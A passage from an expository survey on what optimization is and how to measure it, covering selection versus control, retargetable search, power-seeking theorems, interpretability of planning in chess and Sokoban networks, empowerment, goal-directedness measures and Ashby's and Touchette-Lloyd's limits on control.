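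Some commenters doubt that this is a difference in kind. A spreadsheet is also physical, so only where the information is stored has changed. One commenter suggests that even a thermostat has a map, though an extremely abstract one. It registers only "too low" or "not too low", so it could do the same job connected to a water tank or a car's throttle.

### Solving each problem or learning the answers

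Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes optimizers by when they do their computation. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches. An amortised optimizer learns from many solved examples to go straight from a problem to an answer. "Amortised" means that the time taken to learn is spread over all the later uses. If a search takes 100 seconds per problem, and a network takes a million seconds to train and a hundredth of a second to answer, the network takes less total time after about 10,000 problems.

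With more computing power, the direct optimizer approaches the best solution, while the amortised one approaches the best possible summary of its examples, which may not include a good solution. Many systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, neural networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is ahead, and a search starts from those suggestions and estimates. People also combine them, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when something is new and important.

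A commenter in a discussion of Millidge's essay observes that a direct optimizer is almost exactly what Hubinger and colleagues mean by an optimizer. A purely amortised chess player would not be an optimizer under that definition. But if it made the same moves as a program that searches, the two would score the same on every measure based on outcomes. The search behind the amortised player's moves happened earlier, during training or in whatever produced its training examples.

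### Recent uses of the distinction

Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour produced by selection. A hacker finds a way into a computer by thinking about it, while bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because those without resistance die. People who mistake the second kind for the first tend to expect it to cope with new situations and to see intentions that aren't there. They may also underestimate how much optimization went into it, because they can't see anything computing. Douglas's terms don't match Demski's. Douglas counts a program that searches ahead in a board game as predictive, while Demski treats that search as a standard case of selection.

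Douglas lists gradient descent among his examples of selection. One commenter doubts that it qualifies, because it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replies that it in effect picks the best of all the small steps it could take. By that standard, a ball rolling downhill would seem to count as selection too.

Yudkowsky's May 2026 revision of a reference entry on optimization combines selection and control. It describes an optimization process as one that moves the world into improbable states by searching for actions and plans that it predicts will lead to them. A thermostat that doesn't search would not meet this description. *Slop and Beauty and Infinite Power* (2025) applies the distinction to culture, suggesting that entertainment gets worse as its production becomes more like selection, as when an algorithm picks from thousands of videos every few hours.

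*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) uses control to question whether utility functions describe goals well. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. Ngo thinks an architect with a vision of a cathedral works similarly. The architect can tell which changes bring the building closer to the ideal, but might have no answer if asked to choose between lotteries with different chances of two imperfect cathedrals. If so, the architect lacks the preferences over lotteries that are needed to define a utility function.

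Ngo expects control to work best close to the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course, but a student who hopes to become one is too far away to steer and first has to select a plan. That makes selection look like the outer process and control the inner one. Ngo then suggests that the standards for choosing a plan come from another control process, in which people keep adjusting their lives to fit their idea of who they are.

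A commenter replies that the student is still controlling in Demski's sense, because nobody gets to try several careers and keep the best. An example closer to selection is a dancer who learns half a dozen dances, performs them all for a coach and enters a competition with the one the coach prefers. The dancer only has to trust that the judges' taste resembles the coach's. Someone who picks a dance before learning any has to predict much more, including how well they will dance it.

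## Search that can be redirected to a new goal

Flint's *The ground of optimization* calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while it goes on optimizing. For example, changing a few memory registers is enough to make a robot that carries a vase to one corner of a room carry it to another. No change that small will make a ball roll to a different place in a valley. A tree is an intermediate case, because changing the shape of its leaves would take the same edit to the DNA in every cell.

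Flint doesn't quantify this, but we can for the robot. If it stores the vase's destination to the nearest centimetre in a room 10 metres square, there are a million possible destinations, and 20 bits are enough to specify one. Changing the destination doesn't affect the robot's ability to grip a vase and steer around furniture.

A system can be retargetable without doing any search. Turning a thermostat's dial changes its target, although the thermostat never compares options. But the dial can only be set to temperatures. The more ambitious idea is that a capable optimizer contains something like a dial that can be set to almost any goal.

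### What goes in and what comes out

*What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a man whose job included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned them all by practice. Wentworth infers that people have a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The process also needs the constraints on the plan and a model of what actions will lead to. Building that model and carrying out the plan are separate from the search.

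Wentworth thinks people plan by starting with the tightest constraint. Many people imagine search as inventing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which he considers too inefficient to be how people plan. For someone planning a trip to the grocery store, the tightest constraint may be a full calendar. The choice of store can wait, because there are plenty. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a time late in the day. Each step rules out a huge number of plans before anyone has to consider them.

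Ignoring most of the constraints at first is called relaxing the problem, and it works for many kinds of problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and its length gives a rough estimate of the remaining distance. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, can use this estimate to rank each partial route by its length so far plus the straight-line distance remaining. If the goal is four blocks east, a step east scores 1 + 3 = 4 and a step west scores 1 + 5 = 6, so the algorithm explores the eastern route first. If we move the goal to four blocks west, the same calculation reverses the scores.

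Search can also split a problem into subgoals. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, we can look for a route to Sacramento and another from there to Seattle. Both are route-finding problems, so the search can call itself with new endpoints. This only works if the search accepts goals as inputs.

A commenter objects that Wentworth's definition is too broad because it includes the standard formula for least-squares problems, such as fitting a line to data. The formula gives the best answer for a wide class of problems without comparing alternatives. The commenter would reserve "search" for processes that compare alternatives.

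If a trained AI contained a general-purpose search, people might be able to change its goal directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes finding the AI's search process and its internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends", then making that concept the goal of the search. This assumes that the AI has both. Wentworth admits that someone still has to choose the right goal, and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, for which a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

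### The same behaviour from a table

Suppose a city has 1,000 street crossings, and a table lists the best next turn from each crossing to the railway station. A driver who follows the table takes the same routes as one who uses a search program, so measures based on results give both drivers the same score.

If the driver wants to go to the hospital instead, the search program needs only the new destination, but the table is useless. Tables for every possible destination would need 999,000 entries in total. If a street closes, the program can find a detour once someone corrects its map, but the table still directs the driver down the closed street.

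Wentworth expects training to favour search partly because search is much more compact. If the training problems vary enough, one general procedure uses fewer of a network's parameters than many special ones. That leaves more parameters free to vary, so more settings of the network implement the general procedure and training is more likely to find one of them.

One commenter, who had previously argued that training doesn't select for internal search, finds the point about relaxing problems persuasive but rejects the one about compactness. He thinks the usual training methods favour small parameter values, not short programs. He also argues that if most parameters were free to vary, a large language model should be shrinkable to a tenth of its size or less, but in practice performance drops sharply after a reduction of about half. Another commenter replies that even half would be a lot of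 free parameters.

### Most settings choose from the larger set

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem about retargetable decision-makers that makes no assumption about what is inside them. Their first example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the player always picks the ending with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

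| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

The player survives in four of the six cases. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's turns each assignment that leads to the ghost into one that leads to fruit.

The theorem generalizes this argument. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and consider all the settings of a decision rule that we can get from one another by permutation. Suppose there are n permutations, each of which turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose also that the new settings are all allowed and all different. Then

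number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof works by counting settings. If k settings favour A, each produces n settings that favour B. These are all different, so at least n × k settings favour B. In the game, n is 2, but with one deadly ending and 100 safe ones, n would be 100.

The rule doesn't have to be good at anything. A player who picks an ending at random survives two times in three, whatever the utilities are. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1, so five of its six settings lead to survival. The theorem doesn't apply to a player who always chooses the ghost, because no permutation changes that choice.

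The rule with six numbers also shows that most settings don't always lead to the larger set of outcomes. If we reverse the rule, so that only the number 1 leads to fruit, most settings lead to death, although there are more kinds of fruit than ghost. Most settings lead to the larger set when the rule treats all outcomes alike, so that moving a high utility to another outcome changes the choice to that outcome. The theorem also counts every setting equally, whereas people who design a system may pick its settings with a particular result in mind. People disagree over what the theorem implies about AI systems seeking power.

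Turner and Tadepalli's main application retargets a training process by changing the reward it uses to train a player for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early training algorithm, explores too poorly to find its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward will get it to train a player that leaves. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well enough that changing the reward probably could. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. But this kind of retargeting means training a new player, so it doesn't show that we could give an existing player a new goal by changing a few of its parameters.

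### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it contains a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search. They tested the network without the search on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version didn't.

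Leela's network stores information separately for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the activity that a slightly altered position produced there. They focused on the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for that square had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most important unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds. A simple classifier that read the network's activity could also predict the player's later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

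So the network uses information about future moves, at least in difficult positions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly from one position to another.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that the network doesn't always play the correct move it finds. They worked out which move the network would have played at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, some intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, many of which required a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move instead.

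Sandmann and colleagues then changed the network's activity in a late layer so that it would give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The change made its play bolder, but its goal was still to win. Jenner and colleagues' edits only damaged the look-ahead, so neither experiment redirected it towards a new goal, such as losing the queen as fast as possible.

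### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity which way it would later push a box off each square. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

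The researchers then edited the plans. In 200 specially built levels, the player could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and normally took the short one. The researchers added activity that meant "never step here" along the short path and activity that pointed towards the long one. The player then took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of cases. A similar edit to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. These edits changed the route, but the player still put every box on a target.

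Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, came closer to testing for an editable goal. They used a classifier to find activity that partly predicted which target the player would fill next, then edited that activity. The player's behaviour changed accordingly in only 4.6% of cases, compared with 49% when they edited the network's representation of a box's direction. Perhaps the network doesn't store its next target in one place, or perhaps the classifier detected something that only correlates with the target. They also looked for signs that the network assigned values to competing plans and chose the best, but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network had a plan but didn't search.

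*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, found a mechanism that looks much more like search. The network starts paths at the boxes and at the targets and extends them towards each other, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps. When the network has two routes for the same box, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The group had trained the network on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

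The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The network accepts some goals as inputs, since each new level puts the targets in different places and the paths grow back from wherever they are. The targets are therefore a richer version of the thermostat's dial. But other preferences have no obvious place where someone could edit them. For example, the network tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner, although it doesn't seem to represent a route's length.

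### A planned rhyme

The most suggestive evidence from a language model comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often represented possible rhymes internally before it began the second line of a couplet. In one poem, activity for the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the line that would end with it. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they also added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green".

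Here an edit replaced a small goal, and the model found a new way to reach the replacement. A redirected search should look like this at the scale of one line of verse, but the result doesn't show that the same mechanism handles larger goals. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that such explanations hold only for the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's connections applies to every input.

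### Whether there is one place to put the goal

Commenters under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubt that trained systems will contain a search that works equally well for any goal. One cites Stockfish, a leading chess program, which speeds up its search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, its search could still run, but the program would lose much of its skill because these heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

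Wentworth replies that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for reaching almost any town, and someone short of time should check the calendar first when planning either a holiday or a workout. Both points seem right for their own examples. If Stockfish were given the goal of collecting pawns, its rules for how the pieces move would still apply, but it could not judge which positions are good for that goal. A system therefore keeps more of its competence after a change of goal when more of that competence is knowledge of the world rather than knowledge of what helps with one goal.

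Another commenter argues that a system can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can do only 10¹⁵ calculations. If it considers ten plans, or even a million, most of the work is finding good candidates, and a new goal might not change how the system finds them. Wentworth answers that the search can generate its own heuristics by relaxing each new problem. He would replace only the outermost goal and let the search keep setting its own subgoals. The commenter accepts that a trained system could work this way but expects search to play a smaller part, with more of the system tuned to the tasks it trained on.

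The experiments partly support both sides. Leela and the Sokoban network both look ahead, so they do more than recall memorized answers. But in Leela, a tendency toward safe play can override the look-ahead, and Sandmann and colleagues cite other work in which neural networks do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that we don't have a clear idea of what search would look like inside a network. Failing to find it is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't there.

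Language models are retargetable in an everyday sense, since changing a few words in a prompt can switch one from writing a poem to fixing a program. This could be explained by a single search that takes the prompt as its goal, or by many separate skills that the prompt selects among. The two would behave alike on familiar tasks. Telling them apart would require giving the model a goal for which it has no ready-made skill, or changing the goal inside the network and seeing how well it still performs.

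## Comparing the world with and without the optimizer

Editing a network's goal can show what the goal contributes to the network's behaviour. Similarly, we could find out what a whole system contributes by removing it and comparing the outcomes. On this view, a system's optimization is the difference it makes to how good the outcome is.

In 2012, Altair found that he couldn't say exactly what "without the optimizer" meant. It could mean that the matter making up the optimizer is gone, that the matter is still there but not acting, or that the optimizer never existed. The second reading also requires deciding what counts as not acting. These questions are manageable for an AI that affects the world through a single cable, but harder for evolution, which has no off switch. They are also harder for a forest fire, because removing the burning matter would remove the forest too. Altair counts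 the fire as an optimizer because it reliably turns forests into burnt forests.

### Four baselines for one car

Suppose a driverless car is parked outside the house of someone who has a train to catch. It can drive to the station (utility 8), stay parked (0), drive the wrong way (−6) or hit a wall (−22). It drives to the station. The table compares this result with four baselines, all of which assume we have already picked out the car as the thing to replace.

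| Baseline | What happens instead | Expected utility | Car's gain | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The passenger walks and catches a later train (3) | 3 | 5 | Infinite |
| Null action | The car stays parked | 0 | 8 | Infinite |
| Random outputs | Each option is equally likely | −5 | 13 | 2 bits |
| Reference agent | Older software reaches the station three times in four and otherwise stays parked | 6 | 2 | 0.4 bits |

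The first two baselines have only one possible outcome, so any better outcome scores infinitely many bits. The removal baseline also depends on what would replace the car. If the car had never existed, the passenger might have booked a taxi, worth 7, and the car's gain would shrink to 1. A null action is easy to identify for a parked car, but letting go of the wheel at motorway speed is not neutral.

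A commenter on Altair's essay proposed the random baseline, which treats every possible output as equally likely. An AI on a one-gigabit connection could send any of 2^1,000,000,000 signals each second. Altair objected that random outputs can be very destructive. A car steered at random hits things, while a car with no abilities stays where it is. In the example, a car that stays parked gains 5 over the random baseline and scores 1 bit of optimization power.

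The commenter replied that a car steered with zero intelligence is the same as a car with someone blindly fiddling with its controls. It is dangerous only because engineers designed it to turn small inputs into large effects. A random program on an ordinary computer would mostly do nothing. Both of them have a point. The parked car is the right baseline for judging whether the trip was worth making, and the randomly steered car is the right one for judging how well the software uses the controls.

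*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* suggests using a fixed reference agent, such as one that always takes a null action, as a "measuring stick". Putting this agent in the same environment gives a probability for every state at each later time, and those probabilities can serve as the baseline for optimization power or for Garrabrant's measure. This makes the baseline explicit, but someone still has to choose the agent.

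The choice of baseline matters less when we only compare the utility gains of two cars on the same street. Reaching the station gives 8 more utility than staying parked, whatever baseline we subtract from both. The baseline matters more when we ask whether a system optimizes at all, or compare systems in different situations.

For evolution, the commenter first suggested comparing an organism's genome with random DNA. A later suggestion, which looks more practical, is to list the mutations that arose in a population over some period, including those that natural selection weeded out, and compare the actual population with imaginary ones that each kept a random subset of them. This removes the effect of selection but keeps the variation. Ten mutations would give 1,024 such populations.

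Fire was harder to fit. The commenter suggested comparing a burning surface's oxidation rate with the average rate for other surfaces, but also thought the poor fit might mean that it isn't useful to call a fire an optimizer. Altair wanted a method that would find the relevant quantity without needing a clever person to pick it.

### Dividing by the spread of the options

The car's gain of 13 over random outputs depends on the scale of the utilities. As with the fishing boat, we can divide the gain by a standard deviation, which another commenter on Altair's essay proposed. Here it measures how far the options' utilities typically lie from their average. The four options differ from the average by 13, 5, −1 and −17. The squares of these numbers average 121, so the standard deviation is 11:

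score = (utility of the chosen option − average utility) / standard deviation = 13/11 = 1.18

Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them leaves this score unchanged.

Shrinking the agent's influence doesn't change the score either. Suppose a prisoner has four options worth 0.8, 0, −0.6 and −2.2, a tenth of what the car's options are worth. Choosing the best one still scores 1.18. The first commenter thought this was right, because a man in a prison cell isn't less intelligent for having less freedom. Oddly, the score depends on where a disability comes from. If the options are the signals that leave the brain, paralysis caused by damaged nerves needn't lower the score, but paralysis caused by brain damage can.

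Losing options does lower the highest possible score, though. With n options, the maximum is √(n − 1), reached only when one option is good and the other n − 1 are equally bad, so a prisoner with only two options can never score above 1. The score also depends on how we list the options. If we count ten different ways of hitting the wall instead of one, the car's score for reaching the station rises to 2.49.

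### Empowerment

The prisoner lacks something, even if it isn't skill. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed a measure of how much an agent can affect what it later senses, whatever its goals are. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players noticed the value of having many moves available.

Let A be a sequence of n actions and S what the agent senses after the last of them. Then

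empowerment = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of a channel, here the channel from actions to sensations. If there is no noise, it is simply the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the actions can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes.

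A robot on a large tiled floor can stay put or step in any of four directions, and it senses which tile it is on. One action can leave it on any of five tiles, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but they lead to only 13 different tiles, so its two-step empowerment is 3.7 bits. In a cell the size of one tile, its empowerment is zero. Noise also lowers empowerment. A light switch that does the opposite of what you want one time in four gives you 0.19 bits.

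Only effects that the agent can sense add to its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes a grid with a box in the middle. When the agent could push the box but sense only its own position, every starting square had the same empowerment. When it could also sense the box, the squares near the box had higher empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by adding to the formula a choice of which parts of the world the agent wants to control.

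Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so it is the same for a brilliant robot and an idle one with the same body in the same place.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary number of steps. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether that number is odd or even. They propose measuring how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals.

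Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the step before. V*(s) is the largest total the agent can expect if it starts in state s. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of V*(s) − R(s) over the reward functions

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

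Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent can only get that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can stay or move to a second state and remain there, it can choose the better of the two, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers. With three such states, its POWER is 3/4.

Now suppose the agent can visit the second state but has to come straight back. For γ close to 1, its POWER falls from 2/3 to about 7/12, because it can no longer stay in the second state. Its empowerment stays at 1 bit, because it can still be in either of two states after any number of steps.

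The result depends on which reward functions we average over. If they all reward only the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results that hold for most ways of swapping rewards among states. Turner and Tadepalli later used the same approach for retargetable decision-makers.

POWER also assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. You could choose the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure you have the power to win, even though you don't know which one it is. Turner and colleagues suggest using the best policy the agent knows instead. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With the same random rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 if the agent can find the other three states, and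 to 5/6 if it can find all five.

### Optimization at a distance

Another problem is that any system can be said to optimize its own behaviour, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrated with a brick. Wentworth's solution is to count only optimization of things far away, meaning things separated from the system by many intermediate variables. Someone who plans a party affects the guests' evening through a long chain of events, but a rock in the corner barely affects the rest of the room.

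This also makes the boundary around an optimizer less important. Air molecules constantly collide with your skin, but nobody would call those collisions actions. According to Wentworth's *Telephone Theorem*, information survives a long enough chain of interactions only if every link passes it on perfectly. Distant events therefore depend on a small summary of what you do, and Wentworth defines your actions as the contents of that summary. The summary is much the same whether we draw the boundary at a driver's skin or at the outside of the car.

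Wentworth then argues that bits of optimization can only be lost along the way. He measures them at each stage by the KL divergence of the actual distribution from a reference distribution. Let A be the optimizer's output and B the next thing it affects. We can split the divergence for the pair in two ways:

D(A and B) = D(A) + D(B given A) = D(B) + D(A given B)

Only the optimizer differs between the two cases, so A affects B the same way in both and D(B given A) is zero. D(A given B) can't be negative, so D(B) can't be larger than D(A). The same argument applies to every later link.

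For example, if a switch would be on half the time and someone keeps it on all the time, that is 1 bit of optimization. If the wiring from the switch to a lamp reverses the signal one time in four, the lamp is on three quarters of the time, and 0.19 bits remain. If the signal then passes through a second link with the same fault, 0.05 bits remain.

One commenter applies this to a video game that accepts about 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, or 36 million in an hour. However well you play for that hour, you can reliably bring about only events that random inputs would cause with a probability of at least one in 2^36,000,000. Someone else points out that the natural reference is a player who presses nothing. In that case, pressing any key makes the divergence infinite, and the theorem sets no limit.

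Another commenter imagines sending a server a few lines of code that start up a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. This takes few bits, because the chance of typing those lines at random isn't very small. Someone replied that this is correct, but that choosing the superintelligence's goal would take more bits. The bits limit how precisely you can select a distant outcome, but not how large a change you can cause.

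### Changing the world to see what adapts

We can also leave a system in place and change the consequences of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size blocks a pipe as well as a purpose-built plug, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

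In the main example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose three times in four and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left.

The experimenter changes one of these probabilities and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse starts to go left. It also switches sides if the ice now usually carries it the wrong way. The experimenter removes the causal links one at a time to find out what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese.

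Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that varies one thing at a time, holds the rest fixed and records what responds. They prove that the algorithm correctly identifies the decisions and the goals they serve under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make any variable depend in any way on its causes.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Similarly, a trained neural network whose parameters no longer change usually isn't an agent by this definition, while the process that trained it is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) extends the approach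 to groups and proves that, under certain conditions, a group can't count as an agent.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. The measure from MacDermott and colleagues, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, gives a number. As with the mouse that ran towards the cheese, the number is how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. To assume as little as possible, they base each prediction on the most random policy that reaches a given level of success. For a decision with n options, the score is

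average of log₂(predicted probability of the chosen option) − log₂(1/n)

If the driverless car always goes to the station, it scores 2 bits, the maximum for four options. A car that always stays parked scores 0.17 bits, because the best prediction from these utilities gives staying parked a probability of 28%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues consider only utility functions over chosen variables, such as states of the world, and exclude the system's own actions so that a brick doesn't score highly.

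One test of the measure used a simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The agent's score fell towards zero as more of its moves were made random. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered the score for the true goal, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those mattered.

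One of their theorems suggests that we can look for evidence of distant goals without waiting for their outcomes. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's.

One awkward feature of the measure is that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones, because a true goal should still predict behaviour after the change.

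Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a mouse that looks for cheese where there is none. Nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese, so it scores zero, the same as a mouse wandering at random. This is much like Taylor's objection about the person groping for missing matches. They also consider two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal model. Game theory offers ways to handle the loop, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

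Another difficulty is that a clumsy agent may try hard and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could achieve if it made full use of its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

If random actions would earn 10 points and an agent's abilities would allow it to earn 30, the agent scores 0.75 when it earns 25. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

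In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, given a measuring tool that was usually off by several per cent. They first tested each model on the parts of the task separately to estimate its abilities. Most models scored below 1, often because they stopped measuring too soon when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

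## How much information control requires

What a controller can achieve depends on its information as well as its abilities. Several theorems state how much information any controller needs about a system to achieve a given degree of control. The oldest is the law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby.

### Requisite variety

Suppose a ferry crosses a river to a dock directly opposite. Depending on the day, the current carries it 0, 100, 200 or 300 metres downstream. The captain can respond only by steering straight across or aiming 200 metres upstream. The table shows where the ferry lands, in metres downstream of the dock.

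| Drift from the current | Steer straight across | Aim 200 m upstream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 100 | 100 | −100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | 100 |

The captain can reach the dock in only two of the four currents, and can't reach any other landing place in more than two either. No column contains the same number twice, so each of the two responses leads to a given place for at most one current. The four currents therefore produce at least two landing places. To land at the dock every time, the captain would need four different aims. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby summarized this by saying that only variety can destroy variety.

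The law also has an entropy form. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

If we know the response, each landing place corresponds to exactly one current, so we are as uncertain about the landing place as about the current. Not knowing the response cannot reduce that uncertainty. With four equally likely currents, H(D) is 2 bits. A choice between two aims carries at most 1 bit about the current, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the landing place remains. If the captain picks an aim by tossing a coin, the responses have just as much variety but carry no information about the current, and the uncertainty about the landing place rises to 2.5 bits.

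All this assumes that no column contains repeats. If a funnel-shaped harbour guided the ferry to the dock from anywhere nearby, one response would work for several currents.

### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that allows for such funnels. Their theorem has three variables:

- X, the state of the system before the controller acts
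- C, the controller's action, which may depend on X
- X′, the state afterwards, which depends on X and C and possibly on chance

A blind controller is one whose action is independent of X. (Engineers call this open-loop control.) Let ΔH = H(X) − H(X′) be the amount by which the system's entropy falls, and let ΔH_blind be the largest fall that any blind controller can achieve. Then

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;C)

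So each bit of information about the system can reduce its entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. The proof in Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), takes five steps:

1. Pick one action c and consider only the occasions when the controller takes it. On those occasions, the starting states have the distribution p(x|c).
2. A blind controller that always took action c, starting from that distribution, would get exactly the same results. So H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − ΔH_blind.
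3. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_blind.
4. Knowing the action can't increase our average uncertainty about the result, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C).
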